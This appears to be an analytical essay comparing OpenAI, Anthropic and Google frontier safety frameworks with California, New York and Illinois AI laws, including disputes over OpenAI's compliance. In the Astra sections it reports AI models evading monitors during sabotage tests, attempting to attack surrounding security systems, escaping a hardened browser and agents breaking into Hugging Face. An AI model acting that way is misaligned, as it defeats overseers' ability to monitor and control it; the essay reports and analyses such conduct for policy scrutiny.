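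Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits Google to releasing a model with dangerous capabilities only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. A single paragraph on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research institute GovAI welcomes much of the new version but objects to this part because Google doesn't disclose who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. People at Google presumably know the answers, so this is a simple form of partial acoustic separation, in which outsiders know the standard but not who applies it.

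### What counts as safe enough

OpenAI defines severe harm fairly exactly, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It is less exact about how far its safeguards must reduce the risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The framework mostly adds a procedure in which staff list the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and set the level of effectiveness each safeguard must reach. The framework doesn't include those levels.

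The people who decide also have several ways to reach approval. For misuse of a High model, they can treat a route to harm as covered if the model resists attempts to misuse it, monitors catch the misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. The earlier decision about whether the model is High "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

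*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, finds version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but says it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works. That criticism seems right about the standard, but less so about the procedure. Releasing a High model without a report on its safeguards would plainly breach the framework, while people could dispute whether weak safeguards breach it, because the word "sufficiently" is open to interpretation.

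Anthropic uses a table to separate its promises from its ideals. For each dangerous capability, one column lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt and another lists those it recommends to the whole industry. The demanding language is mostly in the industry column. There, a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon "should make a strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it. For models that could automate AI research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but doesn't guarantee a level of safety. A reader who skims the table could easily mistake the recommendations for promises.

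Anthropic's executives must explain in a Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks. This is a different kind of question from OpenAI's. A large risk can be acceptable if the benefit is large enough, and Anthropic counts its ability to contribute to safety research and policy among the possible benefits of building more capable models.

Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It wants safeguards in proportion to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". It also sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may soon reach a dangerous level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the dangerous level and forms a response plan. If the assessors judge that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. A threshold that triggers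 too early does need adjusting, but the people who adjust it work for the company that wants to release the model.

### When a rival has released something similar

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose. If criminals can already buy a model that breaks into company networks, a second such model may give them very little. All three companies let their decision-makers consider marginal risk, but on different terms.

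OpenAI's terms are the most specific. If it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

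OpenAI's ordinary procedure also takes rivals into account. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The procedure does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. The same fact about a rival could therefore lead OpenAI either to announce that it is lowering its standard or to conclude, without an announcement, that the existing standard has become easier to meet. An outsider would probably notice only the announced change.

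Google has no separate clause. The people who decide there consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, the strength of Google's own safeguards, and the scale of the release. They may also accept weaker security for the model's weights than Google recommends, for example if it at least matches the security of similar models elsewhere. Two companies with equally weak security could both pass on that ground. OpenAI's formal clause avoids this problem because two companies cannot each be more protective than the other.

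Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if an argument from marginal risk "plays a major role in a decision to move forward". When Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and relies partly on such an argument, the report must also cover what Anthropic knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its reasoning, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy doesn't specifically assign the job of deciding whether the argument's role was major, so it seems to fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who handles questions of interpretation.

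Appendix A of Anthropic's policy covers the opposite possibility, that competitors' behaviour might require more caution. Its main commitments concern "highly capable" models, defined as those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
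- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay as needed until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. This applies to any model, but it doesn't necessarily involve a delay.

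These commitments don't cover a race in which Anthropic is level with a careless competitor. Anthropic would not be in the lead, and not every competitor would be safe, so neither promise to delay would apply. Anthropic explains the omission as a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice makes everyone worse off. If careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. It also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, which leaves the choice with its executives.

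The reasoning behind marginal risk is sound for a single release but can go wrong over several. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 2 per cent. One poorly guarded model raises it to 5 per cent. A second model gives attackers little that they lacked and raises it to 5.2 per cent, and a third raises it to 5.3. The later companies can truthfully report that they added almost nothing, but only because earlier models were already available. If the first company then fixes its model's safeguards, the chance barely falls, because attackers can switch to one of the others.

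Anthropic partly addresses this difficulty by committing to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. A reader of such a report would see the 5.3 per cent as well as the 0.1. OpenAI requires that an adjustment not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which would rule out one large increase but might allow a series of small ones.

### One model, three procedures

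Suppose all three companies have trained the same model, called Heron. It can find useful security flaws and exploit them without human help in reasonably well-defended networks, but it cannot break into the best-protected systems. It is no better than existing models at biology or AI research. For the past month, a rival has been selling an equally capable model with safeguards that are easy to get around.

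At OpenAI, Heron fits the description of a High model for cybersecurity. Staff must therefore protect its weights and prepare safeguards against misuse before any outside release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. Readers of the framework are likely to remember the sentence "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards", but the Safety Advisory Group must also judge whether those safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, taking into account what the rival's customers can already do. If the group decides that they don't, the chief executive can reject its advice.

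The permitted grounds for a rejection are less clear. OpenAI makes the chief executive responsible for "accepting any residual risks", but it also requires High models to have sufficient safeguards before release. Together, these clauses seem to let the chief executive disagree with the group about whether Heron meets the standard, but they do not let the chief executive agree that it fails and release it anyway. Outsiders could tell whether the chief executive had disagreed with the group or overridden the standard only if the company published its reasons.

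Google's decision-makers start with a different question, because Google defines its cyber threshold by expected harm. Heron crosses the threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The rival's model doesn't affect that comparison. If Heron crosses the threshold, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe to release, and the unnamed governance function must accept the remaining risk. The rival's model matters at this stage, because Google's decision-makers may reason that Heron adds little to a market that already has something worse.

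Under the framework, Heron is acceptable for development and release if it falls just short of the threshold. Google added a lower tier of thresholds in April 2026, but only for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might evade human control, so cyberattacks have no lower tier. Google states in the framework that it aims to "prevent models posing unacceptable levels of risk from being deployed". Whether that aim would keep Heron from being deployed depends mostly on a forecast of how much damage attackers would do with it.

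Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, a category the company dropped in February 2026, so Heron crosses no threshold. Experts can still assess its hacking ability in a Risk Report, because the policy's list of threats is only a minimum. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then ask whether Heron's benefits justify its risks. If the existence of the rival's model is a major part of their answer, they need approval from the board and the Trust. Appendix A's promises to delay don't apply, because Heron cannot do the work of Anthropic's researchers.

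Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under the current policy, Anthropic could hold Heron back but wouldn't be required to.

### OpenAI's order to halt development

OpenAI has since applied its framework to a real model more dangerous than Heron. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The framework's instructions for a Critical model include "halt further development".

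On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company introduced stricter security and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet it. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. OpenAI attributed this slowdown both to Astra and to a separate incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

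The full instruction helps explain the partial pause. OpenAI must halt development only until it has set standards for the safeguards and security that a Critical model needs. Because it writes those standards itself, it can end the halt by settling on them. The halt also applies only to a model that has already reached the Critical level. For a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, the framework requires extra safeguards during development and "extreme caution", and Astra's status on 7 August was arguably closer to that. On a stricter reading, a company that can't rule out the danger should act as though it exists and stop all work until the standards are set. The framework doesn't specify which reading decision-makers should adopt.

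In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release. It released the model two days later. Because OpenAI announced both conclusions together, there was never a time, on the public record, when it had declared a model Critical but still considered its safeguards insufficient.

The people deciding whether to release Astra had to weigh mixed evidence about its safeguards. In tests where people try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published no pass mark with those figures, so readers can see an improvement but cannot tell how close Astra came to failing. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems, Sol tried in 56 per cent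 of cases and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI treated the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. A fixed rule requiring monitoring to be at least as reliable as before might have stopped the release.

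### The case for leaving room, and the objection

Astra's case is also a good argument for discretion. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included the answers, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser. A framework that tied the Critical level to a score on the public test would have relied on a number that OpenAI distrusted. Using holistic judgement, OpenAI gave Astra a stricter classification than any earlier model.

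Anthropic gives similar reasons for its own flexibility. When it stopped specifying tests in advance in 2024, it explained that such tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious about others. Its threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to write. In July 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether a model would cross the threshold if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but a slowdown in other sources of progress cancelled out the gain. It decided that the model would not, because there would be no sign that overall progress was about to speed up.

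That is a reasonable answer to a question few people would have foreseen. But it also makes the threshold harder to reach, and it came from the company that builds the models in question. The objection to discretion is strongest here, because a chief executive cannot step aside as a judge with a stake in a case would have to.

Judges also have to give reasons, and the three companies differ in how far they commit to doing the same. Anthropic commits to explaining in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and it published how it interprets the research threshold in the policy's list of changes. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarise what it discloses. Google's disclosure clause is narrower. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to share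 relevant information with the appropriate government authorities and may consider telling other organisations.

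## What does the law require, and why do some companies now have two frameworks?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Before then, they did so voluntarily. The European Union has similar requirements, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that start later. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by writing a second framework for regulators while keeping their first. Anyone who wants to know what either company has promised must now read two documents, only one of which California can clearly enforce.

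### California's Senate Bill 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten matters. These include setting capability thresholds, choosing safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting model weights, and reviewing the evidence before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. The law lets the company choose its approach to each matter, so it can set its thresholds high or low and use outside assessors often or rarely. But the state can penalise a company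 for not following its published framework.

Larkfield, the imaginary company, promised outside tests in its framework, while an internal instruction let colleagues do the testing if no expert was free. Writing that instruction might not break the law, but releasing a model under it would, because Larkfield would have failed to comply with its own framework. Larkfield would commit a second violation if it then stated in the model's system card that it had followed the framework, because a large developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance. The statute makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with the framework.

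The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a company says about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, whether or not the statement appears in a framework.

A company can change its framework at any time, but it must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This seems to let a company apply a new rule for almost a month before outsiders can read it. Anthropic promises in its voluntary policy to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect.

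Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar answer to Kant's test, in which the police keep the date of a raid secret but are open about their policy of making raids.

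The statute also requires three kinds of report.

- With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report.
- For models it uses internally, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests.
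- After a critical safety incident, a developer reports to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Even if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law until someone was hurt as a result.

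The definition of catastrophic risk is also limited to foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore excludes a cyberattack in which a criminal closely supervises the model, however much damage the attack does.

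The statute is stricter than the voluntary frameworks in one respect on marginal risk. It excludes the risk from information that the public can already find in much the same form, but only if that source isn't an AI model of the same general kind. A developer therefore can't use the exclusion on the grounds that a rival's model already provides the information. However, the statute doesn't stop a developer from writing a marginal-risk clause into its own framework.

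Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law classes as large. The statute is mainly a means of getting information, and it gives officials no new power to stop a disaster, even if they learn from it that one is imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises this lack of an emergency response.

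### What European regulators can read

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can choose to sign a Code of Practice, which gives them a way to meet those duties. A company that signs must write a Safety and Security Framework and give the full text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public may receive only a summary.

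METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a company that wants to satisfy both the Code and SB 53, and it marks the legal source of each clause. Under the template, the company assesses four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, it defines tiers of capability and estimates when its models will reach the higher ones. It usually reassesses its most capable model every six months, and lets independent evaluators test versions with few safeguards. Adopting the template would go a long way towards satisfying both laws, but METR states that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

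The European arrangement is close to Dan-Cohen's two chambers, with regulators in one and the public in the other. It also resembles Woods's proposal that a trusted third party should inspect what an organisation keeps secret. The AI Office can compare the full framework with the summary and notice if the company has left out an exception, but outsiders have to trust it to do so.

### New York and Illinois

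New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. For example, the Act now uses revenue instead of computing power to determine which developers count as large, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. One remaining difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act as well as enforce it. The department might use that power to require more detailed frameworks than California does.

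Illinois went further than either state with Senate Bill 315, the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor also receives unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

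These audits will check whether companies comply "with their own standards", as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) puts it, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. California and New York also considered requiring audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required them every year from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law doesn't. New York lawmakers removed a similar requirement during negotiations.

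Of the three states' framework duties, only California's is in force. Some Illinois duties begin in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
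|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Set separately by the Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

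### The paired documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain in detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and kept its existing Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary. California law requires OpenAI to follow the new framework. In the EU, the same document serves as the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework, which is not published in full.

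| | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sabotage and loss of control; manipulation |
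| What counts as a catastrophe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | The plain meaning, such as a threat to human existence | Thresholds set by law |
| Models covered | Not tied to a legal computing threshold | Models that meet California's or the EU's definition | Public models, and internal ones that add significant risk | Anthropic's "frontier models" |
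| Who may amend it | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The legal team runs the process; board bodies oversee material changes | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not given in Anthropic's announcement |
| Can California penalise a breach? | Not clearly | Yes | Not clearly | Yes |

The legal documents cover more kinds of risk than the voluntary ones. Heron, the imaginary hacking model, crosses no threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But according to the Transparency Hub, a web page where Anthropic describes its safety practices, the company's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and sorts models into tiers. Anthropic's staff would have to assess Heron under that framework.

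The legal documents also cover smaller disasters. If a model helped criminals release a chemical that killed 200 people, the death toll would exceed the 50 deaths in OpenAI's governance framework but not the thousands in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's voluntary threshold is higher still. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with examples such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves numerical definitions to its compliance documents.

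These different definitions may matter less in practice than they seem to. OpenAI's governance framework defines its second tier for biological and chemical threats in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses to define High. A model that reaches one threshold would probably reach the other, whatever number of deaths OpenAI had in mind.

Anthropic's voluntary policy requires its Risk Reports to cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if no customer has access to it. OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

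How each company amends its documents also suggests whom it wrote them for. OpenAI's legal team oversees updates to the governance framework and decides which are necessary. Safety staff, the chief information security officer, the general counsel and others can propose changes. OpenAI presents material changes to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which may mean less than approval. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must approve every change to the Responsible Scaling Policy and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about it.

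### Which document guides the people who decide?

The Preparedness Framework seems to be the document OpenAI works from. In the governance framework, OpenAI identifies which of its companies is legally responsible in the United States and which in Europe, but refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more about who governs a release. It also says it will use the Preparedness Framework to "define and operationalize" its approach to the most serious risks. When OpenAI announced its conclusions about Astra in August and September 2026, it called the model Critical, which is the Preparedness Framework's term for what the governance framework calls Tier 3.

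Anthropic is more explicit, calling the Responsible Scaling Policy "our internal guidebook" and the other document "our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". So executives at both companies appear to work mainly from the voluntary document, while the enforceable one is mainly for regulators.

The two frameworks can require different things for the same model, though this isn't strictly a text gap, because the public can read both. Suppose OpenAI finds that a model still in training is Critical for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework would require OpenAI to halt development, but the governance framework has no such requirement. It allows development to continue if the model's remaining risk is acceptable. A reader might infer that development must otherwise stop, but that inference is a much weaker basis for an enforcement action than an instruction to halt.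 If OpenAI kept training the model, it would plainly break its voluntary rule, but it might not break the one that California can enforce.

SB 53 requires a company to implement its framework as well as publish it, so employees can't ignore the compliance documents. For most models, following the voluntary document will probably satisfy the compliance one too.

### Is the enforceable text the thinner one?

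Both companies give similar reasons for having two documents. Anthropic announced that its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to reflect what the company believes best practices should be, even when that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. It also wanted to keep the policy focused on its most important measures, without adding every legal obligation. OpenAI says its governance framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and expects the Preparedness Framework to cover situations where its practices go further.

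It makes some sense to keep a voluntary framework separate from the one the law requires. Legal definitions differ from state to state, and a policy rewritten for each state would be hard to use. If a company could be penalized for breaking any ambitious promise, its lawyers might also remove those promises, but the safety staff could still include them in a voluntary document.

But the law may not enforce a promise that goes beyond it. Larkfield could move its promise of outside testing into a voluntary policy and write in its compliance framework only that it "may consult outside experts". It could then release a model without outside tests and still follow its compliance framework. OpenAI's governance framework uses similarly loose wording: "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". This division could be one of Dan-Cohen's strategies even if nobody planned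 it, because a lawyer who reviews the enforceable text has an ordinary professional reason to prefer "may" to "will".

The public could easily misunderstand which commitments are legally binding. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise existing practices and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. When it later announced the compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensures that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is a fair description of commitments in the compliance framework, although a company can still change them if it publishes the change and a justification. But someone who had followed the endorsement might reasonably think that the Responsible Scaling Policy had become legally binding too. Steiker has a similar worry that the public overestimates how tightly the courts constrain the police.

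SB 53 may still cover the voluntary documents, at least in part. It defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both companies' voluntary documents contain such protocols. OpenAI also states that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". The Attorney General could argue that the company must also follow the voluntary text. The companies could answer that the statute refers to a single framework and that they have clearly identified which one.

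The ban on misleading statements is a more secure basis for a penalty. A company doesn't necessarily mislead anyone by breaking a promise it meant to keep. But if Larkfield kept telling customers that it followed its voluntary policy after its executives had stopped following it, the company would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. It could be penalized for that statement even if the policy itself were unenforceable.

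It is still unsettled how much detail the enforceable text needs. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into effect. If the regulator accepted a general description of each topic, companies would be encouraged to keep their specific promises in the voluntary document. The two documents would become more alike if it expected thresholds and named decision-makers.

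### Google, Meta and xAI

Public evidence does not show whether Google, Meta and xAI each use one document or two. METR listed a single safety policy for each of them in December 2025, but it listed only one for Anthropic too, which published its second that month. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all three companies, like Anthropic and OpenAI, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but it does not establish that any of the three separated its legal duties from its voluntary commitments.

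The institute concludes that the five companies' frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. A single document would not fix those weaknesses. If Google relies on its Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, for instance, California can require it to follow its rule that "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before a release, but the Attorney General would first have to find out which person or group that is.

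## Have companies' decisions matched their published rules?

The public record contains one fairly clear mismatch, at xAI, and several disputes in which a company and its critics largely agree about what happened but disagree about what the rule required. The two best-documented disputes concern OpenAI. Its long system cards give critics more to check, so this doesn't show that OpenAI breaks its rules more often than its rivals do. Most of the allegations also come from one nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies.

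### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

A table in OpenAI's framework lists the dangers of capabilities rated High and the safeguards they require. For High cyber capability, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale use of the model inside the company. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. These safeguards protect OpenAI from its own model, which might otherwise sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems while employees are using it.

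The clause has no condition about what else the model can do, but the column on dangers does. In that column, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around technical safeguards could, in conjunction with "a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

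The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column, arguing that because Codex was High and OpenAI was using it internally, the company needed the misalignment safeguards, which it did not appear to have. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, five days after OpenAI published the system card. The card supports the factual part of the allegation. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for five months, but the monitors reviewed the model's actions only after it had taken them. By OpenAI's account, this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which staff show that safeguards work.

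OpenAI said the clause did not apply. In a note in the card, the company said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and it believed Codex lacked that autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported that belief.

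The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the language "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

OpenAI's reading has some logic to it. A safeguard is normally meant to address the danger listed beside it, and this danger depends on autonomy. A model that can find a software flaw but loses track of its task after a few steps is unlikely to run a secret campaign inside a company.

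But two other passages in OpenAI's framework count against that reading. The first already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any category, so the cyber clause would add little if it had the same condition. The second lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments staff can use to show that a model won't cause harm on its own. So even on the strict reading, OpenAI could have relied on Codex's lack of autonomy, but it would have had to make that case with evidence in a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess.

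The evidence about autonomy was mixed. The security company Irregular tested Codex, and its *Model Evaluation* found that the model completed none of the long attack scenarios and consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent between stages. But OpenAI's card reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw Codex still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI concedes that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

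OpenAI treated uncertainty about Codex in two different ways. It rated Codex High because it could not rule out dangerous cyber ability, but it left out the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. If it had applied the first standard to both questions, OpenAI would probably have needed the safeguards.

This case is close to a text gap because OpenAI applied a condition that outsiders could not find in the published requirement. Only internal records could show when the company's decision-makers adopted that condition. If they had read the clause this way since April 2025, OpenAI had an unpublished internal rule. If they adopted that reading shortly before the launch, when someone noticed that the safeguards weren't ready, the case looks more like a practice gap with a later justification.

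Either way, the condition meant fewer safeguards, and OpenAI disclosed it only when it released the model, so outsiders could not object beforehand. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reported in September that the company had not updated the text since April 2025. Seven months after the dispute, the clause still did not state the condition, although OpenAI continued to apply it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the framework requires safeguards for internal use of Astra because of its "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously".

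The Midas Project also alleged a breach of California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. In February, the framework that the law made binding was most likely the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI did not publish its separate Frontier Governance Framework until May. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute remains unresolved, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a company releases a model.

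### GPT-5.6, Astra and the missing risk tiers

The Frontier Governance Framework gave OpenAI a second way to rate its models. The framework describes tiers from one to three for three of its four risk categories. OpenAI says that it reviews each category's tiers when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk, and that it publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" at launch.

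OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, found that none of the three system cards assigned a tier in any of the four categories or had sections corresponding to them. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. It put most weight on the missing assessment of loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

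OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, invested heavily in evaluating emerging risks, and shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In the reply as Forlini reported it, OpenAI did not say whether it had assigned tiers privately.

The omission matters more in some categories than in others, as a comparison with Astra's card shows.

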